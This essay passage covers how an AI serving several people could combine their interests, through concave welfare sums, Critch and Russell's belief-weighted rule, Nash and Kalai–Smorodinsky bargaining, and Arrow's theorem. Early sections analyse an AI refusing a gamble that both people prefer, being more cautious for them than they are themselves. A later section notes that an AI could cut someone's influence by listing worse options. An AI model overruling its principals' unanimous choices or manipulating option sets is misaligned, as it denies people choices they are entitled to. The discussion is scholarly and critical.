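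On this view, the two people's agreement about the coin carries little weight because it depends on neither knowing who will lose. The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, who also favour judging by outcomes, write, "Policymakers should focus on the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects." They note that policymakers who did this would typically spend more on preventing pandemics and terrorist attacks, which pose a small risk to everyone but harm a few people very badly.

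### Gambles that create no inequality

Fleurbaey accepts overruling unanimous gambles, but he rejects the expected concave sum because maximizing it means overruling people even when no inequality can arise. Suppose the coin gives both people 1 or both people 0. Each expects 0.5 from the coin, so both prefer it to a certain 0.4. The expected sum of square roots is 1 for the coin and 1.26 for the certain 0.4, so the AI again refuses the coin, because it is more cautious on people's behalf than they are for themselves.

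His alternative replaces each outcome's sum with its equally distributed equivalent, the utility level that would be just as good if everyone had it. The AI then maximizes the expected value of that level. With the square root, an outcome of (1, 0) is as good as 0.25 each, so the AI still turns down the coin that makes one person lose. If the two people win or lose together, the equivalent is either 1 or 0, so the coin's expected value is 0.5 and the AI accepts it.

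The drawback is that the choice can depend on people it cannot affect. Suppose one person can have either a fair coin flip for a utility of 1 or 0, or a certain 0.4. If nobody else counts, the AI chooses the coin flip. If we add a bystander whose utility is 1 whatever happens, the coin flip has a value of 0.625 and the certain option 0.666, so the AI chooses the certain option. The bystander could be someone who died centuries ago. An AI following this rule would therefore need to settle whose lives count before it could decide whether to let a patient try a risky treatment.

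Utilitarians take these examples as a reason to drop f. They argue that when the AI refuses the coin flip, it lowers both people's expected utility, so neither had a self-interested reason to want the refusal. Prioritarians can answer that someone will lose, and that this person's loss matters more than the winner's gain.

The conflict is less severe when decisions are small and numerous. If the AI faces the same choice 100 times with independent coins, and utilities add up over time, each person ends with about 50 from the coins or exactly 40 from playing safe. The expected sum of the square roots of these totals is 14.1 for the coins and 12.6 for playing safe, so an AI maximizing it would choose the coins. An AI that applied f to each decision separately would play safe every time and almost certainly leave both people worse off. The disagreement between prioritarians and utilitarians is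 hardest to avoid for large risks that people take only once, such as surgery.

### Do expected-utility numbers measure welfare?

All of this assumes that expected utility measures how good a gamble is for a person. Harsanyi's theorem uses the utilities of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that if someone's preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. Sen objected that these numbers describe choices under risk and need not measure welfare, and the economist John Weymark developed the objection. *Lessons from economics* traces mistakes to economists' use of "utility" for both a person's good and a number that represents preferences.

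The difference can remove the conflict over the coin. Suppose 1, 0.4 and 0 are levels of welfare, and both people are cautious and rank gambles by the expected square root of welfare. Each then prefers the certain 0.4, which scores 0.63 against 0.5 for the coin. Under Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights, the AI should now maximize the expected sum of the square roots of welfare. This sum is concave in welfare, and maximizing it leads the AI to choose the certain 0.4, as both people prefer. The coin example therefore needs the assumption, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "Bernoulli", that a gamble is better for a person exactly when it gives them higher expected well-being.

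This way of keeping the concave sum efficient works only if f matches each person's own attitude to risk, which leaves no room to choose f for fairness. If one person is cautious and another is not, the same f cannot match both.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that the dispute is about words. She suggests that before decision theory, terms such as "well-being" did not refer to one precise scale, so Harsanyi was entitled to supply one. But an AI developer still has to choose a scale. Hibbard's simulated people rate futures from 0 to 1, and nothing guarantees that they would rank gambles by expected rating. A developer could ask them how they rank gambles. If someone is indifferent between a future rated 0.25 and an even chance of futures rated 1 and 0, then taking the square root of the ratings matches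 that person's caution for that choice, and an AI that did so would not overrule them.

### When stakeholders disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that if two stakeholders differ in both their utilities and their beliefs, then, apart from special cases, no AI that maximizes expected utility with one set of beliefs and one utility for each outcome can respect all their unanimous preferences. Roughly, such an AI must value an outcome in each possible state of the world by multiplying one probability by one utility. The weighted sum of the stakeholders' expected utilities adds two such products for each state, with different probabilities and utilities, and these generally can't be reduced to one product that uses the same utility function in every state.

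*Servant of Many Masters* (Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, 2017) shows what efficiency beforehand requires instead. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will be red and a 10% chance that it will be green. Bob's probabilities are the reverse. Neither cares about the colour.

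If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. But it could give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if the cake is green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, so both prefer this bet to sharing.

No fixed weights can produce the bet. Let Alice's utility have weight r and Bob's 1 − r. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, sharing it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − r), whatever the colour. The robot therefore gives Bob the cake if r is below ⅓, shares it if r is between ⅓ and ⅔, and gives it to Alice if r is above ⅔. At exactly ⅔, sharing ties with giving Alice everything, so the robot could let the colour break the tie, but Bob would still expect a utility of at most 20. Likewise, Alice would expect at most 20 if r is exactly ⅓.

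The weights have to change when the robot sees the cake. The derivation begins with the plans available beforehand. Because the robot can also choose between plans at random, every efficient plan maximizes w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, where E₁ is Alice's expected utility by her beliefs and E₂ is Bob's by his. Each expectation is a sum over the things the robot might observe. Separating out the part for an observation o shows what the robot should maximize once it has seen o:

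w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁(o) + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂(o)

P₁(o) is the probability that Alice gave to the observation, and E₁(o) is her expected utility given that it has happened. Bob's terms are defined the same way. So the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what it saw. If the weights start equal, seeing a red cake changes their ratio to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, giving her the cake scores 27, sharing it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3.

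The calculation has the same form as a Bayesian belief update, but it changes how much each person's interests count. In Critch and Russell's proof, the AI acts as though a weighted coin had decided whether it was in Alice's world, where only her utility matters, or in Bob's. If Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every observation, the ratio of their weights stays constant and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

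If the robot sees three red cakes in a row, and Alice and Bob each treated the colours as independent, the ratio reaches 729 to 1. A small gain to Alice would then outweigh a large loss to Bob, even in decisions unrelated to cake.

A robot maximizing a concave sum chooses the bet only if it applies f, here the square root, to each person's expected utility under their own beliefs. Each person expects 27 from the bet and 20 from sharing, so the bet wins. If the robot instead applies the square root to outcomes, it shares the cake whatever the colour, because sharing scores 8.9 and giving one person everything scores 5.5. As with the coin, the robot must commit to the bet in advance, because it would otherwise switch to sharing once it saw the cake.

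### Efficient by whose beliefs?

The bet gives Alice and Bob a total of 30 whatever the colour, while sharing gives them 40. If the true chance of red is q, Alice can expect 30q from the bet and Bob 30(1 − q), so at least one of them can expect no more than 15. By any single belief about the cake, the bet leaves at least one of them worse off than sharing. They both prefer the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about the chance of red.

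Mongin (2016) called agreement of this kind "spurious unanimity". Those who argue against deferring to it distinguish tastes from beliefs. Bob is the authority on how much he likes cake, but evidence can show that he is wrong about its colour. The distinction matters more when an AI knows more than the people it serves. Under Critch and Russell's rule, the AI evaluates each person's interests using that person's own beliefs, updated on the AI's observations. If a patient is convinced that a useless treatment works, the rule can count the treatment as a benefit to that patient.

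In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a remedy that respects unanimity only when people agree on the probabilities that matter to the choice. The AI then maximizes a weighted sum of utilities using a weighted average of everyone's beliefs. With equal weights, it would put the chance of a red cake at 50% and share the cake.

Averaging people's beliefs can go badly wrong when they have different evidence, as Mongin and Pivato show. Suppose A and B both start by giving three possibilities probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. A then learns that the third is false, and B learns that the first is false. Together, their evidence shows that the second is true. But each of them now gives it only 4%, so the average is also 4%. An AI in this position should ask for their evidence instead of averaging their beliefs.

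Critch and Russell assume this has already happened, or at least that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Their rule is easiest to defend in that setting, such as when two governments are negotiating over a shared AI and neither will accept the other's forecasts. Critch (2017) argued in an earlier version of the work, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, that if sharing a system is not attractive enough to both sides, they may hurry to build competing systems and neglect safety. A plan from which each side expects 27 could persuade them to share when a plan worth 20 would not. The loss from 40 to 30 might be worth accepting if the realistic alternative is an arms race.

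That argument is much weaker for members of the public who never negotiated the terms and may not know that they are betting. Even between governments, the parties must still be willing to uphold the agreement after the result is known, as Critch and Russell acknowledge. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing from an agreement that he had valued at 27.

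## Would every stakeholder agree to be served this way?

In the cake example, Bob has reason to back out only after he sees the cake, but other stakeholders may have reason to refuse an AI's plan from the start. They will compare it with the disagreement point, which is what each of them gets without a joint arrangement. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, but any one person can cause disagreement. An arrangement is individually rational if it gives every stakeholder at least as much utility as the disagreement point does. Maximizing a welfare sum doesn't guarantee this, because the sum doesn't include what people could get by leaving.

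### Pooling two machines

Suppose A owns a machine that provides 64 units of computing time and B owns one that provides 36. An AI that scheduled both machines together could cut idle time and provide 125 units. A's utility from x units is again 2√x, and B's is √x, so on their own they get utilities of 16 and 6. Neither is worse off sharing than alone if A gets between 64 and 89 of the 125 units and B gets the rest.

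| Arrangement | A's units | B's units | A's utility | B's utility | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | 64 | 36 | 16 | 6 | – |
| Plain sum | 100 | 25 | 20 | 5 | B |
| Sum of logarithms | 62.5 | 62.5 | 15.8 | 7.9 | A |
| Nash bargaining | 77 | 48 | 17.5 | 7.0 | nobody |

B would get less than B's own machine provides under the plain sum, and A would get less than A's own machine provides under the sum of logarithms. In either case, they would go back to their own machines and lose the 25 extra units. The Nash bargaining solution instead maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point, (2√x − 16)(√y − 6), where x and y are A's and B's units. Both gain under this solution, so both have reason to agree to it.

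Maximizing the sum of square roots also gives about 77 and 48 units here, but this is a coincidence. If A's own machine provided 81 units and the pool stayed at 125, maximizing that sum would still give A about 77. A would refuse, since it could get more alone. Nash bargaining would give A about 85 and B about 40.

A developer could fix a welfare sum by maximizing it only over arrangements that everyone would accept. In the original example, the plain sum would then give A 89 units and B 36, so B would gain nothing from pooling. The sum of logarithms would give A 64 and B 61, so A would gain nothing. Whoever gains nothing may leave as soon as pooling becomes even slightly inconvenient.

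With three or more stakeholders, groups can leave too. The core is the set of arrangements in which no person or group could make all its members better off by leaving. Suppose C, who has the same utility function as B, joins with a machine that provides 25 units on its own, and the pool rises to 160. Maximizing the product of all three gains gives A about 76 units, B 48 and C 36. Everyone does better than they would alone, but A and B together get slightly less than 124 units, and they could have 125 without C. To keep them, C would have to accept 35 or fewer.

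Sometimes the core is empty. If any two of three people could produce 120 units together, but all three could produce only 150, some pair could always do better by leaving, because giving every pair at least 120 units would take a total of 180.

### Nash's axioms

The mathematician John Nash derived this solution from general assumptions instead of proposing the product directly. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who can choose any available agreement or a lottery among agreements. The solution rests on four axioms:

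- **Efficiency.** No available agreement is better for both people.
- **Symmetry.** If the possible gains look the same from both sides, both people gain equally.
- **Scale invariance.** Changing the zero or the unit of someone's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- **Contraction independence.** If some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one does not, it remains the choice.

We can see why these axioms lead to the product by rescaling both utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). The gains from any agreement then add up to at most 2. If an agreement's gains added up to more, a lottery that gave that agreement with a small enough probability, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have a product above the maximum of 1.

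All the available agreements therefore lie within a larger symmetric region where the gains sum to at most 2. If every agreement in that region were available, (1, 1) would be the only choice satisfying efficiency and symmetry. By contraction independence, (1, 1) remains the choice when only the real agreements are available.

Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, shows that individual rationality, which here requires both people to gain, can replace the efficiency axiom without changing the result. So any rule that satisfies the other three axioms and always leaves both people better off is also efficient.

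Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack. Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4. Their sum would rise from 17 to 18, but their product would fall from 60 to 56.

Scale invariance means that the AI doesn't need to compare utilities between people. In the pooling example, the 2 in A's utility function doesn't affect the bargain. The solution resembles the sum of logarithms, but the logarithm applies to how much each person gains, not how well off they are. A person with poor alternatives can therefore gain a reasonable amount and still be much worse off than everyone else.

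### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, drop contraction independence and reach a different solution from a different set of four axioms. Their rule gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain they could get without anyone doing worse than at the disagreement point. This amounts to applying maximin to those fractions.

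In the pooling example, A could get at most 89 units and B at most 61. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same share of their largest possible gain in utility, here about 53%, which leads to almost the same split as Nash bargaining. But if A's software can use no more than 80 units, the two solutions differ more. Nash's solution doesn't change, because A can still use the 77 units it assigns. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now gives A about 74 and B about 51, because A's largest possible gain is smaller.

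Kalai and Smorodinsky object that new opportunities can hurt someone under Nash's rule. Suppose two people can choose gains of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.75, 0.75), or a lottery among them. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both give (0.75, 0.75). Now suppose (1, 0.7) becomes available. For any given gain to the first person, the second can have at least as much as before, yet Nash's rule now gives (1, 0.7), so the second person's gain falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each person an expected gain of about 0.77 through a lottery.

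### Strength and threats

Both solutions give better terms to people with good alternatives, and they can give worse terms to people who are cautious about risk. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff that the candidate will charge on European imports, on a scale from 0 to 1. The candidate wants a high tariff and the Union a low one. If each side's utility changes in proportion to the tariff, both solutions set it at 0.5. If the candidate is more cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of the tariff, Nash's solution falls to 0.33 and Kalai and Smorodinsky's to 0.38. Poorer people often have more reason to be cautious, so bargaining could give them worse terms and a reason to hide their caution.

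Threats are a more serious problem. Suppose A can commit to sabotaging B's machine if they fail to agree. The sabotage would leave B with 16 units and reduce A's own holdings from 64 units to 49. The disagreement point becomes (14, 4), and Nash bargaining gives A about 81 units and B about 44. A gains four units from a threat that would hurt both of them, without having to carry it out. An AI that maximized an ordinary welfare sum would ignore the threat because it ignores the disagreement point.

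A defender of bargaining can reply that A is still strong even if we ignore its strength. If A leaves, B has 36 units instead of 48. An arrangement helps no one if people abandon it, and, as Critch warned, states that reject a shared AI may build competing ones. This is a good reason to require individual rationality, but it doesn't show that A should get about half of the extra units.

The sum of logarithms, restricted to arrangements that both would accept, gives A just enough to keep A from leaving. It also makes A's threat useless, because sabotage would weaken A's own alternative. The AI could then return to the equal split, and A would have no reason to refuse. The plain sum with the same restriction is more vulnerable, because the AI would exploit B's weaker position and give A 100 units.

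Individual rationality protects people only if they have an alternative. For someone whose only medical provider is an AI, almost any treatment could be better than the disagreement point.

### Would abundance make people agree?

The engineer Eric Drexler gives the best argument that diminishing returns favour cooperation. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he imagines that advanced AI could multiply humanity's resources by a thousand. He calls outcomes in which all parties make very large gains "Paretotopia".

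Suppose two parties each hold half of the world's resources, and each party's utility is the natural logarithm of what it holds. If resources grow a thousandfold and the parties keep equal shares, each gains ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Taking 90% instead of 50% would add only ln 1.8, or about 0.6. A party left with 10% would still have 200 times as much as it started with. If resources grew by only 50%, a 10% share would leave it with 30% of what it started with.

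Greed also risks conflict. Suppose a party tries to take 90%, and if it fails, the deal collapses and both parties keep what they have now. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 41% with 50% growth, or above 92% with thousandfold growth.

The argument suggests that the choice of rule might matter less, but it doesn't favour a concave welfare sum over a plain one, because these diminishing returns are in the parties' own utilities. If A and B still had 64 and 36 units alone but could have 125,000 together, both would accept the split chosen by the plain sum, the sum of logarithms or maximin. This holds only if the growth depends on their agreement. If their own machines also improved a thousandfold, to 64,000 and 36,000 units, the plain sum would give B 25,000 and B would refuse again.

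Drexler acknowledges other limits in his 2024 article of the same title. He notes that people would probably care much more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million, although a logarithm treats these as equal gains. This strengthens his case if people decide before the growth happens, but once they are rich, they may judge further gains differently. He also says that growth could somewhat ease competition for status, but that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

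Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives reasons to expect that diminishing returns won't last. As people get richer, they satisfy the desires that are easy to meet with money and spend the rest on those that aren't. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to own as many galaxies as possible. Others might want more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has. If two parties care only about which of them has more, growth can't make both better off.

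Parties that value resources linearly can still benefit from compromise. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that groups with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. But the terms would depend on each party's strength. Suppose two such parties could fight over 1,000 units, and the fight would destroy 100 and leave the rest to the winner. If the stronger party has a 70% chance of winning, it expects 630 units from fighting and the other expects 270. Nash bargaining gives them 680 and 320. Maximizing the sum of any strictly concave function of their holdings gives them 500 each, which the stronger party would refuse.

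Large gains from trade remain possible when people want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that people with ordinary ideas of a good future take the Milky Way, and that utilitarians who want as much welfare as possible take every other reachable galaxy. Both groups get nearly everything they want. Two groups with linear aims have less to offer each other, particularly if they want to use the same resources in incompatible ways, such as to worship different gods.

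The timing of the bargain matters. If it happened now, people who still have many easily satisfied desires might get most of what they want with few resources. They would be harder to satisfy after they became rich.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry about threats. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who does. If people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats, the future would lose only two percentage points of its value on a view that weighs good and bad equally. If bad things count 100 times as much as good ones, the future would be worse than nothing. They suspect it would be hard to write laws that ruled out all such threats, partly because it's difficult to define a threat objectively.

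### Whose interests count, and how much?

An AI's owners could also decide to count some people more than others. Hibbard considers what would happen if a privately owned AI replaced his equal weights with unequal ones, c₁ to cₙ, which add up to 1:

welfare = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

Hibbard's equation 10.2 drops the concave function f. Under it, the AI might also count only its owners and weight each by the number of shares they hold. If one person owned the whole AI, the sum would be that person's utility alone. Hibbard warns that unequal weights would create extreme inequality.

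Weighting people by what they contribute doesn't necessarily give them a proportional return. Suppose the AI weights A and B by the computing time they contribute, 64% and 36%. Maximizing the weighted plain sum gives A about 116 units and B about 9, a quarter of what B put in. The weights add to the advantage that the plain sum already gives A. If the AI maximizes a weighted sum of logarithms, A gets 80 units and B gets 45. These are 64% and 36% of the pool, and both gain from joining.

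Non-owners would need some other protection. Hibbard suggests forbidding actions that reduce anyone's utility too much, or setting limits based on people's physical and mental health, but he thinks such rules would be hard to enforce on several competing systems. He also considers letting people opt out of an AI's surveillance. Those who opted out completely would no longer count in its welfare function, so only other people's compassion would protect them. The AI could still affect their lives, so opting out might leave them worse off than if nobody had built it. A person's choice to stay in would therefore be weak evidence that the arrangement was good for them.

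Even with equal weights, people's preferences about one another can cause problems. If a million people would enjoy seeing one hated person suffer, a welfare sum that takes their utilities at face value counts all that enjoyment. Nash bargaining also lets them use their bargaining power to demand that the person suffer.

One proposal in AI alignment is to bargain twice. In the first round, the AI adjusts each person's utility by assuming that everyone else's experiences are already as that person wants them to be, so nobody has a reason to bargain over how other people's lives go. The AI then scores the resulting agreement by each person's original utilities, and these scores become the disagreement point for a second round. People can now make deals about one another's lives, but only if everyone, including anyone whom others hate, does at least as well as in the first agreement.

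The first round removes kind preferences along with cruel ones, and the second restores them only where everyone can accept the deal. The adjustment can also miss some cruelty, such as a wish to experience a perfect simulation of an enemy's suffering, because that wish concerns the person's own experience. The first round also needs a disagreement point. The proposal uses everyone's death, a very low standard for individual rationality, on the assumption that people who can't agree on a shared AI will end up with one that kills them.

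The bargainers are the people alive when the AI starts work, because those are the people whose support it needs. Future people would count only as far as the bargainers care about them. A welfare sum could include future people's utilities directly, even though they cannot refuse.

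## What does Arrow's theorem imply for an AI that serves many people?

A welfare sum adds up numbers that measure different people's welfare. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought this made no sense, and he asked what a group could decide if it knew only how each member ranked the options. In 1950 he published a proof that no method of combining rankings meets a short list of modest conditions. Some AI researchers have since argued that impossibility theorems limit how far developers can align an AI with everyone. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a welfare sum, because the sum uses more than rankings, but the extra information is hard to get.

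### A majority that goes in circles

Suppose an AI is planning a day out for three friends.

| Friend | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | beach | museum | zoo |
| Ben | museum | zoo | beach |
| Cleo | zoo | beach | museum |

Ana and Cleo prefer the beach to the museum. Ana and Ben prefer the museum to the zoo. Ben and Cleo prefer the zoo to the beach. Whatever the AI picks, two of the three people would rather do something else. If it held one vote between two of the options and a second between the winner and the remaining option, the remaining option would always win.

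The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Arrow's contribution was to start from conditions that any method should meet, instead of testing methods one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five:

- **Any preferences.** The method works however people rank the options.
- **A consistent ranking.** The result always runs from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never in a circle.
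- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers one option to another, the result ranks it higher.
- **No dictator.** There is nobody whose strict preferences prevail in every case.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. If Ben changes his mind about the zoo, the ranking of the beach and the museum stays the same.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five requirements when a group of two or more people has three or more options. Majority voting between pairs of options fails only the requirement of a consistent ranking.

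### From everyone to one person

One proof of the theorem uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if the result agrees with its members whenever they all prefer one option to another, whatever everyone else wants. By unanimity, everyone together forms a decisive group. The proof then finds smaller and smaller decisive groups until one contains a single person.

The proof first shows that if a group gets its way on one pair of options when everyone else disagrees, it gets its way on every pair. Suppose the beach is ranked above the museum when the group's members prefer it and everyone else prefers the museum. Now suppose the members rank the beach first, the museum second and the zoo third, while everyone else ranks the museum above both other options. The beach is still ranked above the museum, and the museum is ranked above the zoo by unanimity, so a consistent ranking must put the beach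 above the zoo. The outsiders could rank the beach and the zoo in either order, so by independence the group gets its way on that pair whatever they think. Similar steps cover every other pair.

Now split a decisive group in two. Give Ana's ranking to one part, Ben's to the other and Cleo's to everyone outside. Both parts prefer the museum to the zoo, so the museum comes out above the zoo. There are two possibilities for the beach:

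- If the beach comes out above the zoo, the people with Ana's ranking have beaten everyone else, because nobody else wants that. They are decisive by themselves.
- If it doesn't, the museum must come out above the beach. Only the people with Ben's ranking want that, so they are decisive by themselves.

Either way, a smaller group is decisive. Repeating the split leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

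### What Arrow left out

As Dourado points out in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow stated his result for the case in which "we exclude the possibility of interpersonal comparisons of utility". But if an AI has utilities that can be compared between people, a welfare sum meets all five of Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities instead of rankings. It can rank the options for any utilities to which f applies, the ranking never goes in a circle, and an option that everyone prefers has a larger total. No one person always gets their way, and the totals for the beach and the museum don't depend on what anyone thinks of the zoo.

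The sum still isn't a method of the kind Arrow studied, because the same rankings can produce different results. Suppose Ana prefers the beach to the museum by five units of utility, and Ben prefers the museum by one. The plain sum favours the beach. If the strengths were swapped, it would favour the museum, though neither ranking would have changed.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* discusses an example from the economist David Pearce that supports using this information. Four of five kindergarten children prefer option X, which gives each of them 1,001 toys, to option Y, which gives them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only Y would cure. X wins four to one on rankings alone, but almost anyone who knew the facts would choose Y. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) calls imposing independence on ethical judgements an unfortunate idea.

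Rankings also don't show who is badly off. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and someone proposes taking money from Peter to give to Paul. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it. If Paul were the rich one and Peter the poor one, Paul would still favour it and Peter would still oppose it. A rule based only on these preferences would have to treat the two cases alike, so it couldn't favour the worse-off.

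Whether rankings are enough depends on the AI's job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that rankings are easier to defend as the basis for a vote than for a judgement about welfare. An AI could reasonably ignore how strongly people feel when it counts a committee's votes, but not when it distributes medical care.

### Strength of preference without comparison

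In 1970, Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when utilities measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another, if those strengths can't be compared between people.

Without that connection, the zero and unit of each person's scale are conventions, as they are on a temperature scale. If Ana's utilities are 10 for the beach and 5 for the museum, we could write them as 1 and 0, or as 1,000 and 0, without losing any information about her. We could tell that she feels strongly about the beach only by comparing it with another option, such as the zoo, but under the independence condition the AI can't use her utility for the zoo when it ranks the beach against the museum. The AI can use only the fact that Ana ranks the beach above the museum, so Arrow's proof applies.

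An AI can therefore avoid Arrow's impossibility result either by comparing utilities between people, or by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives and using other options to set each person's utility scale.

### What each rule must compare

Rules differ in which utility comparisons they need. Suppose A's utilities from options X, Y and W are 10, 5 and 0, and B's are 4, 10 and 0. If these numbers are comparable between A and B, any rule that treats people alike and favours higher utilities ranks Y above X, because the better-off person has 10 under both options and the worse-off person has 5 under Y but only 4 under X. The table shows which option each rule selects when we change one person's scale.

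| Rule | Original numbers | A's utilities doubled | 10 added to B's utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Y | X | Y |
| Maximin | Y | Y | X |
| Nash welfare | Y | Y | X |
| Sum of square roots | Y | X | X |

The plain sum needs a common unit, so that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. It doesn't need a common zero, because adding 10 to B's utilities adds 10 to every total. Maximin needs common levels, since the AI must know who is worst off, but it can ignore how large the gaps are. (Doubling A's utilities happens not to affect maximin here, but doubling B's would make it choose X.)

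Nash welfare needs a meaningful zero for each person, such as the disagreement point, but like Nash bargaining it needs no common unit. A concave sum generally needs both a common unit and a common zero, so it requires more information than the plain sum does.

The choice of zero point matters even if it shifts by the same amount for everyone. If we sum the square roots of utilities, 3 and 3 beat 0 and 9, by 3.46 to 3.00. If we measure from a point 100 units lower, the equal outcome becomes 103 and 103, the unequal one becomes 100 and 109, and the unequal one wins by 20.44 to 20.30. The square root is nearly straight that far from zero, so the rule behaves almost like a plain sum of utilities. A developer who chooses the zero point therefore also chooses how much priority the worse-off get.

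### One person, one vote

Hibbard acknowledges that adding different people's utilities has no rigorous basis. But he argues that if an AI couldn't combine them, it could serve only one person, and a powerful AI would make that person a dictator. So he limits everyone's ratings to between 0 and 1, which he compares to the democratic principle of "one person, one vote".

A limit does not by itself give people equal influence. Someone who rates every future between 0.4 and 0.6 can change the plain sum only a fifth as much as someone who uses the whole range. A stricter rule, relative utilitarianism, stretches each person's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1:

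scaled utility = (utility − worst) / (best − worst)

The AI then adds the scaled utilities. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived this rule from axioms in 1999, and *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) extends their result to people who disagree about the facts. Scaling also prevents anyone from dominating the sum by reporting enormous numbers, according to *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019).

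Scaling makes each person's weight depend on which options are on the list. In the earlier example with A and B, we can add an option Z that gives A 5 and B −20. No sensible AI would choose Z, because X is better for both of them.

| Option | A's utility | B's utility | Scaled sum without Z | Scaled sum with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 4 | 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 1.0 + 0.8 = **1.8** |
| Y | 5 | 10 | 0.5 + 1.0 = **1.5** | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 |
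| W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 + 0.67 = 0.67 |
| Z | 5 | −20 | – | 0.5 + 0.0 = 0.5 |

Adding Z makes the AI switch from Y to X. The gap between B's best and worst options has grown from 10 to 30, so each unit of B's utility now counts a third as much as before, while A's weight is unchanged. B loses influence because Z, a terrible option, is available, even though nobody intends to use it.

Using a concave function doesn't solve this. The choice also switches from Y to X when we maximize the sum of the square roots of the scaled utilities, their product, or their minimum. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) points out that Arrow had noticed the problem by 1951.

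*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives two versions of relative utilitarianism by weakening different parts of Arrow's framework. The first scales utilities over the currently available options. It keeps independence in Arrow's original sense, in which preferences about unavailable options don't matter, but the ranking of two options can change when others become available. The second scales utilities over every option possible in the setting, available or not. Its ranking stays the same when the available options change, but depends on preferences about unavailable ones.

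In both versions, an option can change the scale only if it falls outside someone's existing range. If Z had given B a utility of 2, the AI would still have chosen Y.

Changing which possibilities we scale over can reverse the result, as in Pearce's example of the five children. If we scale over X and Y alone, the extra toy is worth a full point to each of the four healthy children, as much as survival is worth to the fifth, so X wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also covers, for each healthy child, a possibility in which that child dies instead, one toy out of 1,001 is worth only a tiny fraction of a point, and Y wins by nearly 5 to 4.

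So scaling over all possibilities gives the better answer here, but somebody must decide what is possible. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* warns that, under a related rule, a planner who could freely choose the reference set could justify nearly any decision. This is a serious problem for an AI that writes its own list of options, because it could reduce B's influence simply by imagining worse outcomes for B.

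Scaling everyone's preferences from 0 to 1 also makes a comparison between people, because it treats the gap between best and worst as equally important for everyone. One person's options may differ only in the colour of a wall while another's include losing a home, but both people get the same range. An alternative is to estimate the comparisons directly. The economist Kevin Roberts argues that if we only lack the information to compare people, and comparison is not impossible in principle, we can estimate some of that information and so overcome some of the difficulties. The estimates may be wrong, but scaling is also a guess about how people's interests compare.

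### Eckersley's case against utility functions

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AIs making high-stakes decisions shouldn't maximize a utility function at all. He doesn't base this on Arrow's theorem, which he thinks may not apply to AI, partly because it assumes that we can't compare people's preferences. (He also attributes it to the need for honest reporting, which is the subject of the related Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.)

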